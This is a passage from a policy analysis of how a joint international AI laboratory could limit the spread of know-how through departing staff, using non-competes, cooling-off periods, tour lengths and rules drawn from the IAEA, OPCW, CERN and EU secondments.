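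An engineer who breaks a cooling-off rule brings home only her own tacit knowledge, not that of colleagues who comply. But tacit knowledge goes out of date more slowly than an algorithmic insight, so she is still very useful after a year's leave. A cooling-off period can therefore make an algorithmic insight nearly worthless if everyone complies, but it mostly just delays the use of tacit knowledge.

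### What happened when Michigan allowed non-competes

The best-known evidence on whether non-competes keep people in their jobs comes from Michigan, which banned them in 1905 and accidentally lifted the ban in March 1985. Legislators passed a general reform of antitrust law that repealed the ban along with several old statutes. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mentioned non-competes, and a local employment lawyer recalled that the change came "out of the blue". The repeal allowed employers to enforce non-competes that had previously been unenforceable.

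Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who were active in Michigan, or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes, before the change. They counted a job change when two successive patents by the same person belonged to different employers. They then compared how the rate of job changes moved in Michigan and in the other states.

In the January 2008 version of the study, the rate for Michigan inventors outside the car industry fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. The rate was another 12.4% lower for inventors who were one standard deviation more specialized than average, and another 11% lower for those whose work built more heavily on their own employer's patents. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, the version published in 2009, reports the same pattern. A speech recognition scientist has few potential employers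 that don't compete with the current one, while a general programmer has thousands. Marta's options would be closer to the scientist's.

Even with a fall of a fifth, about four-fifths of the moves still happened. Mobility in Michigan leveled off after 1985, rather than falling in absolute terms, while it kept rising elsewhere. The result therefore depends on the comparison with states like California, where the technology industry was growing fast. Patent data also leave out anyone who changed jobs and stopped inventing.

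Enforcement also weakened over time. Another Michigan lawyer rated the state's willingness to enforce non-competes at 1 out of 10 before the change, 8 just after it, and between 4 and 6 later, once judges "got sick of noncompetes".

Newer research covers many changes in state law and finds larger effects. According to the economists Reinmuth and Rockall, the share of inventors who changed employers fell by 31% within five years of a typical increase in the enforceability of non-competes, and by 64% at firms with venture capital. Companies also cited their own earlier patents more and other companies' patents less. This pattern is consistent with skills and ideas staying within companies, so non-competes probably contain know-how to some extent.

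Non-compete duties also seem to slow research. Corporate patenting fell by about 14% in the same study, and by 32% in young technical fields. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that companies spent more on research under stricter rules but produced fewer patents. Members who want a joint laboratory to slow AI development might accept or even welcome this. Members who joined to catch up would be harmed in two ways, since they need both the laboratory's discoveries and their own people.

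Findings differ on whether non-competes drive people away. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) tracked 540,780 inventors and found that Michigan's switch to enforcing non-competes pushed its inventors toward states that still refused to enforce them. Inventors with the most influential work were the most likely to leave. One engineer they met had moved from New York to California solely because his old employer threatened to enforce his non-compete, even though his new employer had offices in both places. Reinmuth and Rockall studied more states and found no meaningful increase in moves across state lines.

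A third possibility is that people stay in the region but take jobs that don't use their skills. After Michigan's change, technical workers in the state became more likely to switch industries and earned less when they did, according to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016).

The dispute about migration matters less for a joint laboratory than it seems to. Marta would not have to uproot herself, as the engineer from New York did, to reach a place where her non-compete promise is unenforceable, because her home country is such a place.

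### AI companies and the laws they work under

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Much of frontier AI therefore developed where engineers could join a competitor without a waiting period. Economists have found unusually high mobility in California's computer industry, though they could not rule out that local culture explained it.

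Google DeepMind has large operations in London, where non-compete law is different. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes staff who had to wait months before joining competitors such as OpenAI or Microsoft. Some senior researchers reportedly faced a year of garden leave. Google defended the terms as standard.

DeepMind's non-competes have not kept people from competitors in the long run. Fortune (2026), citing the data firm Zeki, reported that of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures may include staff in California, whom a non-compete could not have bound. They also do not show how long people waited before joining a competitor, and Google may have wanted only a year's delay.

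American law on non-competes varies from state to state, so a joint laboratory would have trouble enforcing a promise at a site in California that it could enforce in many other states. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide, but a federal court in Texas blocked it because the agency lacked the authority. The FTC voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) objected that the rule would have wiped out thirty million existing contracts. The FTC (2026) removed the rule from the federal regulations in February.

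Britain may restrict non-compete clauses. The Department for Business and Trade estimated in a November 2025 working paper that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting six months. A court will enforce a clause only if the employer shows that it is reasonable, and would rarely accept more than 12 months. The options for reform include a complete ban, a ban for people who earn less than a certain salary, and a time limit, which could be three months. The consultation closed on 18 February 2026. TheCityUK, the financial industry's lobby group, said in *Our response to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) working paper* (2026) that the reforms could undermine the competition and innovation they were meant to encourage.

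A salary threshold would hardly affect AI researchers, who earn far more than any likely limit. A three-month cap would affect them a lot, though companies might get round it by using garden leave instead, as the department expects some employers to do. France, Germany and Italy already require employers to compensate people while a non-compete lasts. A laboratory with sites in several European countries could simplify matters by compensating all staff who are bound by one.

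Courts can also take too long to help. Liang Mong-song, a senior research director at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in February 2009 with a two-year non-compete duty. He taught at a Korean university with close ties to Samsung, TSMC's rival, and joined Samsung in July 2011, after the two years had ended. TSMC sued him over its trade secrets. In August 2015, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By the time of the ruling, he had been at Samsung for four years, and the company was already mass-producing an advanced generation of chips that TSMC had expected to dominate.

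No one can say how much of Samsung's progress came from Liang, but his case shows how much a contract's wording matters. If his contract had covered teaching at an institution tied to a competitor, TSMC might have had a claim in 2009 instead of 2011. A joint laboratory's contracts would similarly need to cover universities and contractors that work for a national program.

### How states restrict people with secrets

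Governments can enforce such restrictions more strongly than employers can. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, American intelligence officers who leave certain posts must wait 30 months before doing security-related work for any foreign government or for a company that a foreign government controls or largely finances. They may never do such work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. Anyone who deliberately breaks these rules can go to prison for up to five years.

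A joint laboratory could borrow several details of this law.

- It applies only to posts that the head of an agency has singled out because of the secrets they involve.
- It covers contractors and people on loan from other employers, so nobody escapes it by being on a different payroll.
- A former officer must report any relevant foreign job on accepting it and then at least once a year, and a failure to report is itself a crime.
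- The head of the agency can waive the restriction for up to five years at a time, but only after deciding that this will not harm national security, and must tell Congress about each waiver.
- The 30-month clock stops while a waiver is in force, so nobody can use up the waiting period by working under one.

At recent rates of progress, a 30-month wait would outlast almost any lead in AI training methods. But the law depends on the United States being willing to enforce it, and it treats foreign governments as outsiders, although they would be members of a joint laboratory.

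American export controls treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have also needed a license to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. This requirement applies wherever they are, which makes it closer to a non-compete duty than to a ban on shipping goods.

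Neither type of control would suit a joint laboratory well. Washington would have to license Marta to learn the controlled methods. That license would treat the methods as exported to her country, so it would be odd for Washington to object when she returned there with them. The controls also depend on officials being able to list the technology they cover, so they work better for a data recipe than for an intuition about graphs.

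China has gone furthest in restricting AI staff. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* traces the first known case to DeepSeek, where staff began handing in their passports soon after the company released R1. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba, needed permission to travel abroad. Tom's Hardware says officials reportedly chose people for their importance to China's AI ambitions, not simply by employer or rank. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their trips.

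黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays a Bloomberg report that since September the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives have also needed approval, even for short trips. The requirement is not a total ban, and it is unclear how many families are affected. InternetUA, summarizing the same report, links Beijing's concern to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, which Beijing forced Meta to undo.

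Two formal rules also took effect in 2026. The first, on overseas investment, has restricted sending technical personnel across borders since July, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The second, in force since 15 September, lets the commerce ministry and other authorities bar citizens from leaving the country. The lawyers Song and Guan point out that the authorities can do this only after a breach of export or technology-trade rules that may endanger industrial or technological security, and that nobody can be barred merely because of their job or employer. The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of this power by 6 November. The approvals that Bloomberg describes therefore seem to go well beyond the published law.

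The same regulation could affect people who come back. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, reports that citizens who commit offenses abroad that endanger national security or interests can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after their return. A Chinese researcher returning after three years in a US-China laboratory might worry about how officials would interpret what she had told her American colleagues.

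These controls probably hold back tacit knowledge. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singapore research institute RSIS, predicted that a few elite researchers would still find ways to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers moved less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. But the controls also give ambitious young researchers a reason to leave China before they become important enough for anyone to stop them. The Australian institute argues that open societies should keep their researchers through better funding and a sense of civic purpose rather than copy such coercion.

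### Why a home state would look away

In each of these cases, the government that enforces the rule is the one that would lose the know-how. The United States punishes officers who take American secrets abroad, and China holds back engineers who might take Chinese methods to California. A joint laboratory would need governments to enforce the rule when they stand to gain the know-how. If Marta started work on a frontier training run for her national program two weeks after leaving the laboratory, her own government would have to stop her.

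American states share a constitution and an army, but they still have a mild version of this problem because one state may not enforce a non-compete made in another. Marx, Singh and Fleming describe a 1998 case in which an employee of a Maryland firm took a job in California despite a non-compete. The California court refused to enforce it because it violated California law. California courts also do not let companies avoid this by choosing another state's law in the contract.

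A treaty could require members' courts to enforce the laboratory's contracts, and independent judges might well rule against their own governments. But someone would first have to bring a case, and the evidence would be inside a national program that the laboratory has no right to search. TSMC could at least bring its case in its own country, against a defendant whose new job was public knowledge. A government could give Marta a vague title in a research ministry and never disclose her work.

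Some people will keep a promise that nobody can enforce. Most large companies in California still ask executives to sign non-competes, though courts there generally won't enforce them, and the British government worries that fear of being sued makes workers obey clauses no court would uphold. Marta might also feel bound to keep her promise because her colleagues trusted her. But that is a lot to ask of her if her minister tells her that the country needs her on Monday and that nobody will complain.

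### Three ways to give the duty some force

The first option is for member states to promise in the treaty not to assign returnees to frontier training for a year. This puts the duty on the party that benefits from a breach, and it leaves Marta free to accept any job her government is allowed to offer. It would also be fairly easy to administer for people on secondment, because their home employer already knows where they are.

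To check compliance, the laboratory could give inspectors a list of recent leavers, and each national program could declare who works on its large training runs. Inspectors would look for names on both lists. A program could omit a recent leaver from its declaration, but everyone who worked with that person would have to keep quiet about it. Several hundred engineers are unlikely to do so for long, especially if some of them hope to work at the joint laboratory one day.

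Private companies would be harder to cover. A government that has no power over which staff a company assigns to a project would need a new law. In California, that law would have to override the state's ban on most non-compete agreements, which is well over a century old. Members could impose the duty only on companies that receive public money or chips, as a condition of the grant.

The second remedy is deferred pay. Suppose the laboratory sets aside $150,000 of Marta's pay each year. One year after she leaves, it gives her the accumulated $450,000, provided she has stayed away from frontier training. The laboratory already has the money, so it doesn't need a court in her country. She would have to supply the evidence, such as a signed description of her work from her new employer. The British working paper mentions that employers might turn to the loss of deferred pay if the government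 banned non-competes.

A rich employer can pay Marta the $450,000. Companies that offer researchers many millions would barely notice the expense, but a ministry on civil service pay scales might be unable to meet it. Deferred pay would therefore hinder poorer national programs, which have few chips and could do little with her anyway, but not the programs that other members worry about most. The laboratory could defer a larger share of pay, but people with families and mortgages might then go elsewhere.

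It would also not prevent a false description. If Marta's government wanted her to start early, it could sign whatever the laboratory asked for, and she would receive both the deferred pay and a salary.

The third remedy is to reduce the member's access to the laboratory, which can hurt a government much more than any contract with an engineer. If a member would gain $120 million from using a returnee early, and would lose access worth $500 million if the others found out, it should keep the rule if it thinks discovery is more than 24% likely. A member that depended heavily on the laboratory's models would probably not take the risk.

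Exclusion would be a less credible threat against a member that hosted half the data centers or supplied most of the chips. If the other members cut off the United States, for example, they would lose access to computing resources they depend on. Complete exclusion could also backfire with smaller members, as the American cutoff of nuclear cooperation in 1946 did with Britain. The laboratory would do better with limited penalties, such as refusing new secondees from the offending country for two years or giving it new models six months later than everyone else.

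A sensible agreement would combine a treaty duty with limited loss of access, and use deferred pay mainly to give individuals a reason to refuse improper assignments. Marta could tell her minister that she would lose $450,000, which is easier than telling him she doesn't trust him. This might work reasonably well among close allies whose staff move in both directions, because each member would wait to use its own returnees in exchange for the others doing the same. A government that sent 200 people would give up much more than one that sent 20, and might want a shorter wait.

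None of the three seems likely to work in a US-China laboratory. Neither government would let the other's inspectors read the staff lists of its most sensitive projects, and each would expect the other to cheat. If either thought that a few returnees could decide a contest for military power, no plausible amount of deferred pay would change its mind.

### Freedom to work and the problem of recruitment

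Objections to restricting people's next jobs date back to at least 1414, when, in the earliest recorded English case, a judge threatened to jail an employer for trying to bar a cloth dyer from working in the same town for six months. Balan (2021), an economist at the FTC writing in a personal capacity, argued that non-competes make it harder to escape an abusive employer and deny people a fundamental freedom to work where they choose.

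Full pay during garden leave removes only part of the burden on a researcher. She can pay her rent, and she has a weaker case against the laboratory than if it had left her without income for a year. But AI methods change quickly, and after 12 months away from large training runs she may find that younger colleagues have overtaken her. She also could not move straight from a bad job to a good one, and the good one might be filled before the year ended.

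The laboratory can reduce the harm by letting departing staff publish, teach openly available methods and work on applications. It should also cancel the restriction for anyone it dismisses and anyone who leaves after reporting mistreatment or danger. Otherwise a director could use the restriction to silence a critic who can't afford to resign.

The laboratory will lose some recruits if its terms are strict. It would compete with companies in California, which cannot hold anyone to a non-compete and can therefore promise complete freedom afterward. Few researchers will turn down interesting work solely because of a paid break at the end, but it may be decisive for someone with two good offers. DeepMind's experience suggests that restrictions on publishing can matter too. Fortune reports that more DeepMind staff began leaving for competitors at about the time the company tightened its publication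 rules, which included a six-month embargo on some papers. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since competitors were also offering extraordinary pay.

However, restrictions on leaving can improve the work. The British working paper cites a 2019 study in which moving from no enforcement of non-competes to average enforcement was associated with a 14% increase in training for new skills. Employers may also share more information with staff who cannot take it straight to a competitor. A joint laboratory that could count on a year's delay might let Marta talk to the data team directly instead of waiting for a summary from another compartment. Many researchers would probably accept a single period of garden leave to avoid the daily inconvenience of compartments.

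The laboratory could also leave the choice to its staff. American intelligence agencies restrict later employment only for people in designated posts. They must tell people in writing which posts these are and explain how to opt out of them. A laboratory could do the same with the few teams that know its most valuable methods. If only 20 of its 100 leavers had held such posts, a year's leave would cost $10 million instead of $50 million. Researchers who wanted to go straight home could work on the other teams. Marta would have to choose between the two kinds of team before she saw the recipe.

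## Rotation rules and staff contracts

A cooling-off period starts only when a researcher leaves. The laboratory's contracts also affect when she leaves, how much she knows by then and whether she has a job waiting at home. A rotation rule governs how long staff stay, how posts pass between nationalities or where people may go next.

### How the length of a tour affects what goes home

Suppose a joint laboratory has 600 researchers, with new people arriving at a steady rate and everyone leaving at the end of a fixed tour. Each researcher's skill after t years is 1 − e^(−t/2), where 0 is what she knew on arrival and 1 is everything the laboratory could teach her. She learns fastest at first, reaching 0.39 after one year and 0.63 after two.

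| Length of tour | Leavers each year | Skill of each leaver | Total skill sent home each year | Average skill inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 300 | 0.63 | 190 | 0.37 |
| 4 years | 150 | 0.86 | 130 | 0.57 |
| 6 years | 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 0.68 |

Staff on two-year tours take home twice as much skill in total as staff on six-year tours, because a laboratory with short tours always has many beginners, who learn fastest. With six-year tours, a third as many people leave, but each has learned nearly everything the laboratory can teach, and the laboratory's staff are much more skilled.

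In this model, each researcher learns at a rate of half her remaining skill gap per year, so the 600 researchers together gain 300 × (1 − average skill) a year. If the average stays constant, the same amount must leave. Any contract that makes the laboratory more skilled therefore reduces the total skill it sends home each year.

The total can be misleading, though, because two people with half the skill may not be able to replace one expert. Suppose a national program needs someone with a skill of 0.9 to lead a frontier training run, and reaching that level takes 4.6 years. Two-year tours never produce such a person, while six-year tours produce 100 a year. A member that wanted to catch up might prefer one of these experts to several people with two years' experience, and a member that feared a rival should worry more about the expert.

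The model also leaves out the few people who know how the whole system fits together. If learning this takes five years and several changes of team, six-year tours would give the laboratory about 100 such people at any time, all of whom would leave within a year. With two-year tours, nobody would stay long enough to learn it, so the knowledge would not reach national programs, but the people running the laboratory would lack it too.

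Newcomers also learn from experienced colleagues, and with two-year tours no one would have been there longer than two years, so people would probably learn more slowly than the formula assumes. But AI methods go out of date, and someone who leaves after six years can no longer use much of what she learned in her first year.

Initial training takes up a larger share of a short tour than of a long one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, gives new inspectors six months of structured training, according to its job advertisement *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025). That would be a quarter of a two-year tour but 7% of a seven-year one.

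If a new laboratory hires all 600 people in its first year on six-year contracts, they will all leave in its seventh. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check that states have given up such weapons, adopted a seven-year limit on service in 1999, when it already had staff in place. OPCW (2003) set turnover at an average of one-seventh of the affected staff a year. To protect the organization's finances and effectiveness, it also let the director-general keep some people beyond seven years until 2009. A joint AI laboratory could avoid losing its first recruits all at once by giving them contracts of different lengths.

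### Why international bodies limit how long people stay

Several international bodies with technical staff have chosen similar limits for different reasons. The table draws on OPCW's *Recruitment Information*, IAEA's *Professional staff*, CERN's *Contract Types* and the European Commission's *SNE Privacy Statement*, which covers experts whom national governments lend to the Commission.

| Staff | Usual limit | How someone can stay longer |
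|---|---|---|
| OPCW professionals | 7 years | Up to three one-year extensions, for at most ten people at a time (2023 rule) |
| IAEA professionals | Normally 7 years | A long-term appointment |
| CERN staff | 8 years | An indefinite contract, which few win |
| National experts at the European Commission | 4 years | An exceptional extension to 6 |

The IAEA limits how long its staff serve in order to spread knowledge. It says rotation lets member states benefit from the expertise their nationals bring home, and brings the agency people with fresh experience. This is close to the argument for letting members of a joint AI laboratory take skills home.

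But the 1975 version of the IAEA's *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* forbids staff to give any person or government unpublished information they learned through their jobs, even after they leave. An inspector can take home the skills she gained, but she may not tell her government what she saw in another country's reactor. The same rule would stop Marta from sharing the data recipe but not from using her skill at rescuing training runs.

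The IAEA also keeps many of its experts. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012), which reviews how UN bodies are run, reported that 54% of professionals in the department responsible for nuclear inspections had long-term appointments in November 2011. The share was 18% in the departments for nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation. The agency allows such appointments mainly where it needs continuity in essential work. In 2011, fewer than 34 people left because of rotation, under 3.6% of the professional staff.

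Newer figures suggest that many staff still stay a long time. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counted 1,136 regular professionals in June 2025. Over the next seven years, the agency expected 277 of them to reach retirement age and 83 to finish a final fixed-term contract. Some of the 277 may have joined late in their careers, and more people will presumably reach their contract limits in that time. Even so, copying the IAEA's rule without its exceptions would produce a very different organization.

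The IAEA's managers calculated that hiring two people for seven years each saved €76,000 compared with keeping one person for 14 years. But the Joint Inspection Unit heard of key people who had left without handing over important information, which seriously disrupted the work. Such a failure would be far more expensive in AI. If a poor handover wasted one day of a four-month training run that cost $1.1 billion, the laboratory would lose about $9 million.

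Much of the debate at the OPCW has been about who gets the jobs. According to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), some member states opposed rehiring former staff because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. For these states, a departure is useful because it opens a post, regardless of what the departing employee knows.

The exceptions are meant to retain knowledge. OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the seven-year limit might make the organization less effective, and introduced the one-year extensions, with a review after three years. OPCW (2025) then allowed the director-general to open some posts to former staff, normally after a break of at least three years. No more than 20 may hold such posts at a time, and each may return only once under the policy, for up to seven more years. In one job advertisement, the OPCW asks an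 inspector to help train newcomers and to share what they learned in an earlier period there.

Letting Marta return might suit an AI laboratory quite well. After three years in a national program, she would still have her judgment and might bring back useful ideas. The chance of returning would also give her a reason to keep the laboratory's secrets while she was away. Her home program, however, might worry that she would share its own secrets with the laboratory.

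CERN encourages staff to take their expertise home, but it has also doubled the time they can stay on limited contracts. It raised the maximum from four years to five (CERN, 2009) and then to eight in 2015, as CERN's *Staff Contract Policy* describes. New staff in many key areas needed long training, and the laboratory wanted more work from them afterwards. Candidates had also turned down jobs because of poor career prospects. CERN had promised its member states to hold the number of indefinite contracts at a certain level, so longer limited contracts were one of the few ways left to keep people with scarce skills.

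CERN's main accelerator runs in cycles of about five years, including a long shutdown for repairs and upgrades. Under a five-year limit, people who learned their jobs during one shutdown could have to leave before the next. An AI laboratory might similarly measure tours by the number of training runs they cover. If it attempts one very large run a year, someone on a two-year tour works on only two and is still learning during the first.

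Managers elsewhere have complained about tenure limits too. The head of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) warned in its *Staff Tenure Policy* that the limits left the agency "very vulnerable" to losing knowledge and capable staff. Managers have an interest in keeping good people, so such complaints do not show that members would be better off with longer tours. At the IAEA, most of the national representatives the Joint Inspection Unit met wanted to keep rotation, while most staff who answered its survey opposed the policy or wanted it reformed.

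### Which countries get the posts

A country benefits from rotation only if its nationals get posts from which they can later return. In June 2025, 72 of the IAEA's 180 member states had no national in a regular professional post.

The members of a joint AI laboratory might want posts to pass between nationalities in a fixed order. The most valuable jobs would rotate very slowly. If each head of pretraining served for four years and the post passed through ten countries, the last country would wait 36 years for its turn. The laboratory could spread the skill faster by giving each head several deputies from other countries.

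The directors would also have to decide whether to mix nationalities within teams. A national team is easier to restrict to one part of the work, as Groves hoped to do with the British at Los Alamos. But its members learn to work together, and they might go home as a group ready to start a similar project. Mixed teams would send each country individuals who had worked on different things and had friends in the other members' programs. These returnees might have to build new teams at home, but they could call their friends abroad for help when a training run failed.

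### The EU's rules for experts on loan

The EU's rules for national experts openly expect a benefit for the country that lends them. The Council of the EU (2015), where national ministers meet, envisaged that experts on secondment to its secretariat would gain knowledge useful for future Council presidencies. (The presidency, which involves chairing most of the ministers' meetings, passes to a different country every six months.)

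*Council Decision (EU) 2015/1027* (2015) covers experts seconded to the secretariat of the Council of the EU. They must have worked for their employer for at least 12 months before the secondment and must remain employed there throughout it. During the secondment, they must work solely in the secretariat's interests. A joint laboratory could ask the same of Marta, but her ministry would still control her next promotion.

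Experts seconded to the European Commission must normally come from a public administration or an international public body. The Commission uses this rule to protect its independence from private interests. It allows exceptions only case by case, for other public-sector employers and non-profit universities or research organizations. In AI, the rule would exclude most of the people who have trained frontier models, because they work for companies. A joint laboratory could require them to resign and join as direct hires. If it accepted them on secondment instead, their companies would still be paying people who could see the laboratory's methods.

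Other EU bodies limit how long an expert can serve or how soon they can return. The EEAS (2014), the EU's diplomatic service, required a gap of at least six years before a second secondment. This shares places among more people, but six years is a very long time in AI. Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, offers an initial term of up to two years, renewable to a total of four. An AI laboratory could similarly extend the terms of the people who were learning most, although their home employers might want those same people back.

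### Asking permission for the next job

Article 16 of the EU's staff regulations requires officials who leave to declare any job they intend to take within two years of leaving. The institution can then forbid the job or approve it with restrictions, as explained in the European Commission's *On the Publication of Information Concerning Occupational Activities of Senior Officials* (2022). The same duty covers temporary and contract staff, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Information Regarding Occupational Activities of Former Senior Officials* (2025).

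The institution has to consider whether the new job relates to the official's work over the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. A text republished by IEU Monitoring describes a general ban on lobbying by senior officials for 12 months after they leave. These rules protect the integrity of public decisions. They were not designed to keep technical skill from spreading, and an official who moved to an unrelated job could use anything she had learned about managing a large project.

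A joint AI laboratory could still borrow the procedure, with departing staff describing their next job and a committee deciding whether it is acceptable. This would be more flexible than a uniform cooling-off period, because most leavers could start work immediately. The members would first have to agree whether a job in a national program counted as a conflict of interest. The rule would also need different wording for secondees, who are still employed by the organization they return to.

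Granting permission can become routine. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020) that the ethics rules seemed to have been a mere formality in a case it examined. Members of a joint laboratory might also trade approvals, just as they might trade exceptions to a cooling-off period.

A committee that refused too often would have trouble defending its decisions. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, says that restrictions on former officials must serve a legitimate public interest and be necessary and proportionate, because work is a fundamental right. A ban might meet that standard if it covered only the few people who know an unpublished training method, but it would be much harder to justify if it covered everyone who had worked in the building.

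### A time limit on projects

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* adapts the model of ARPA, the American defense research agency that gives program directors unusual freedom to pursue risky ideas. The blueprint limits research programs to five to seven years but doesn't apply that limit to their staff. When a program ends, the laboratory would usually publish the main results or license them to partner companies and spin-offs.

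CFG wants universities and companies to do much of the research. In-house teams would do the sensitive work and any work that requires people to build up knowledge together over a long time, such as scaling up large models. This is sensible, but it puts the most valuable tacit knowledge in teams whose program has an end date. When the program closes, its staff must move to another program or leave.

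If a team's members all leave the laboratory at once, a national program could hire the whole team. The laboratory could prevent this by offering the most important members a place in another of its own programs a year before their current one ends. Those members would then be career staff in practice, even if their contracts were for fixed terms.

### Career staff can still resign

A joint laboratory could also hire people permanently, with no right to return to their old jobs. Marta would then have less reason to look for things that might help her ministry, and the laboratory could spend years training her without having to give her up on a set date. But she would have no guaranteed job to return to if the members closed the laboratory, so she would probably want higher pay or a generous pension.

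Researchers on permanent contracts could still leave. Suppose a share r of the 600 researchers resigns each year, regardless of how long they have been there. With the same learning curve, the average skill in the laboratory is 1/(1 + 2r). If 10% resign each year, the average is 0.83 and the leavers take a total skill of 50 with them annually, about half as much as under six-year tours. If 25% resign each year, the average falls to 0.67 and the total rises to 100, slightly more than under six-year tours. Permanent contracts therefore keep know-how in the laboratory only if people want to stay.

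Only 1.5% of the IAEA's professional staff resigned in 2011. That rate is a poor guide to AI, because nobody was offering nuclear inspectors millions of dollars to move. Even before the most recent bidding wars, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) described companies such as Google DeepMind luring top researchers with millions in equity. It also noted that governments had trouble keeping technical staff.

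Staff who resign also take their skills to different places than seconded staff do. When Marta's secondment ends, she goes back to the country that lent her. If she instead has a career contract and resigns, she can go to whoever pays most, probably a company in the richest member state or outside the membership. Career contracts could therefore reduce the total know-how that leaves the laboratory but still widen the gap between national programs.

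The laboratory could not make Marta stay, but it can ask for notice. Under the IAEA's 1975 rules, staff on fixed-term contracts of more than two years had to give at least three months' notice, and permanent staff with more than six years' service had to give six months. A laboratory could use that time to move Marta off sensitive work and have her train a replacement.

Members would also be less willing to part with their best people. A ministry that lends Marta for three years gets a better engineer back, but if she leaves for good, it gets only the share of the laboratory's results that it would have received anyway. A small country with five engineers of her quality might try hard to keep all five. Even if the laboratory recruited them directly and compensated the ministry, the ministry could not quickly replace them.

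A mix of permanent and fixed-term staff might work better. Suppose 200 of the 600 researchers have permanent jobs, with 10% resigning each year, and the other 400 serve three-year tours. Average skill inside the laboratory is then 0.60, and the leavers take home skill totalling about 120 a year. Both figures are the same as if everyone served a tour of about 4.4 years. But 133 of the 153 annual leavers have only three years' experience, and most of the people who understand the whole system stay.

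The members would then argue about who gets the permanent jobs. The IAEA's leaders have informally limited long-term appointments to about 40% of professional staff. The Joint Inspection Unit heard of a case where the agency needed two equally competent people, but one had to leave because of this limit, without a convincing explanation. In a joint AI laboratory, governments as well as colleagues would compete for these jobs, because the permanent staff would know the most. Ten members could each have 20 of the 200 jobs, but a country that paid half the budget would be unlikely to accept only 20.
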